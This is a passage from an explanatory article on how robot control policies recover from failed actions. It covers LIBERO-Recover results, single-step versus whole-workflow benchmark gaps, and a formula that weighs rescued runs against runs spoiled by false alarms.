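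The bottom two are world action models, which build on video-generating networks. Liu and colleagues report that these two recovered more consistently across tasks than the others, but acknowledge that a policy can score well on consistency by failing at nearly every task. These two had the lowest success rates at level 1.

Liu and colleagues compare runs from failed scenes with runs from ordinary starts and show that models with high benchmark scores can still recover poorly. Averaged over the four sets of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of ordinary runs but only 23.0% of runs from failed scenes, and GR00T N1.5 in 86.5% and 17.8%. Not all of that gap is due to the failure. In an analysis by stage, average success was between 15.0% and 38.3% before the failure, depending on the set of tasks, and between 0.3% and 6.7% after it. Success before the failure was far below the ordinary scores,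 perhaps because these runs were already going badly, so the drop between the two stages is a better estimate of the harm the failure did.

The cause of that drop is still unclear. Liu and colleagues say their examples don't separate the effects of moved objects, an awkward arm position and imprecise grasping. A builder could test each disturbed scene again with the objects back in place but the arm left where it was. If the policy then succeeds, the moved objects were the main problem. If it still fails, the builder can restore the arm as well.

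Two of the recorded runs show policies continuing after a failed action. In one, the instruction was to open the top drawer of a cabinet. The robot never properly engaged with the drawer but then made a placing movement near a plate. In the other, the robot missed a black bowl and carried its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate.

Extra training on recoveries helped only a little. Four people recorded 3,184 recoveries by steering the simulated robot, and Liu and colleagues trained two policies on these together with the original demonstrations. On failed scenes, success rose from 17.8% to 21.2% for GR00T N1.5 and from 23.0% to 25.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. On ordinary tasks, it rose from 86.5% to 87.2% for GR00T N1.5 and fell from 97.1% to 96.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. Liu and colleagues conclude that the training doesn't carry over to failures in ordinary runs. The OpenVLA-OFT result is weak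 evidence for this because that policy had much less room to improve than GR00T N1.5. It failed only 2.9% of ordinary runs before the extra training, so recovering from a quarter of those failures would add just 0.7 points.

Recovery also improved when the policies carried out fewer movements before observing again. When Liu and colleagues raised this number, called the chunk length, from 4 to 32, success fell in all four sets of tasks. But Lazzati and colleagues found that committing to several movements can make ordinary runs more accurate, so a builder should test any change in chunk length on both clean and failed runs.

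Every attempt in LIBERO-Recover starts after the failure, so the robot doesn't have to interrupt an action chunk or drop a plan it has just been following. Injecting a failure in the middle of a run tests whether it can. A builder can therefore use collected scenes to make the repairs realistic and injected failures to test whether the robot detects a failure.

### Single steps and whole workflows

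Researchers can also look for cascades by comparing how robots do on single steps and on whole jobs. Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark with first results from November 2026, includes both. According to Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese news site, it has 16 simulated workflows set in places such as cafés, warehouses and laboratories. Nine AI models controlled a simulated Astribot S1, a two-armed robot, and none completed any of the workflows. On 80 separate tasks that started from prepared scenes, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, completed 46.

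The results of 46 of 80 and 0 of 16 may come from different conditions, so errors that spread from step to step may not explain the whole gap. The benchmark also has a simpler mode, in which models control free-floating grippers and a movable camera. In this mode, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 2 and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 1. Kiến Thức doesn't report which mode the 80 tasks used. If they used the floating grippers, the difficulty of controlling a body with limited reach also contributes to the gap.

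Even under identical conditions, long jobs fail more often than short ones without any cascade. Suppose a workflow has five steps, each with a 57.5% chance of success (46 of 80), and no step affects the next. The chance of completing all five is

0.575⁵ ≈ 6.3%.

A model would then complete one workflow in 16 on average, and none of the 16 about 35% of the time. With eight steps, it would complete none about 82% of the time. The sample is also small, so a model that fails all 16 workflows could still have a true success rate as high as about 17%.

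The average over single tasks can also underestimate how many workflows a model completes. If the 80 tasks did use floating grippers and each workflow had five steps, that average implies one completed workflow for Claude Fable 5.2, but it completed five. Its successes may have clustered in a few easy workflows.

To measure cascades, a builder has to run the same steps in the same order under two conditions. In one, the robot continues from whatever scene its last step left behind. In the other, the simulator corrects the scene and the robot's record after every step, so each step has a fair start. Suppose the milk task has five steps and the robot succeeds at each in 90% of fair starts. If earlier steps didn't affect later ones, it should complete about 59% of runs. If it completes only 40% without the corrections, the 19-point gap comes from what earlier steps left behind, such as a carton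 in a poor grip. A recovery mechanism could gain at most those 19 points by undoing such effects, although it could gain more by repeating steps that failed outright.

### Subtracting the harm from the benefit

The formula for Backtrack weighed rescued runs against spoiled ones. To see how much harm false alarms do, let p be the share of runs that contain an error, g the gain in success in those runs, f the share of clean runs with a false alarm, and r the share of these false alarms that ruin the run. The change in overall success is

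pg − (1 − p)fr.

Suppose the milk robot makes an error in 30% of runs, and recovery raises the success rate in those runs by 15 percentage points, as in the example with the slipping carton. The overall gain is 0.30 × 15 = 4.5 points. If false alarms occur in 10% of the error-free runs and ruin half of the runs they interrupt, the loss is 0.70 × 0.10 × 50 = 3.5 points. Out of 1,000 runs, the mechanism rescues 45 and ruins 35, for a net gain of 10 runs, or 1 point.

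The same mechanism could do net harm on a robot that makes fewer errors. If only 20% of runs contain an error and nothing else changes, the gain is 3 points and the loss is 4. With these numbers, the mechanism helps overall only if more than a quarter of runs contain an error. Such losses happen in practice: WayFinder's interventions on the coast spoiled some flights that would otherwise have succeeded.

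A net gain of 1 point is also hard to detect. With 1,000 matched pairs, the 95% interval would run from about −1 to +3 points, and a builder would need over 8,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Measuring the gain and the loss separately is easier, and it shows the builder whether to improve the repairs or reduce the false alarms. The builder can also use the separate measurements to estimate the net result if errors were more or less common.

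That is useful because a benchmark's designers choose its share of failures. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* makes a similar point about RoboDojo, where GPT-6 Astra's brief lead depended on how many of the 42 tasks required general knowledge and how many required precision.

In the ProcTHOR test by Wei and colleagues, 29% of tasks were failure tasks. Recovery raised success by 11.5 points on those tasks and lowered it by 2.2 points in the other groups. If those effects stayed the same, the mechanism would lower overall success in any home where fewer than about 16% of tasks were failure tasks. In BEHAVIOR, it would raise overall success even if only one task in 100 were a failure task. A builder who tests in only one of these simulators could therefore make the wrong decision about the mechanism.
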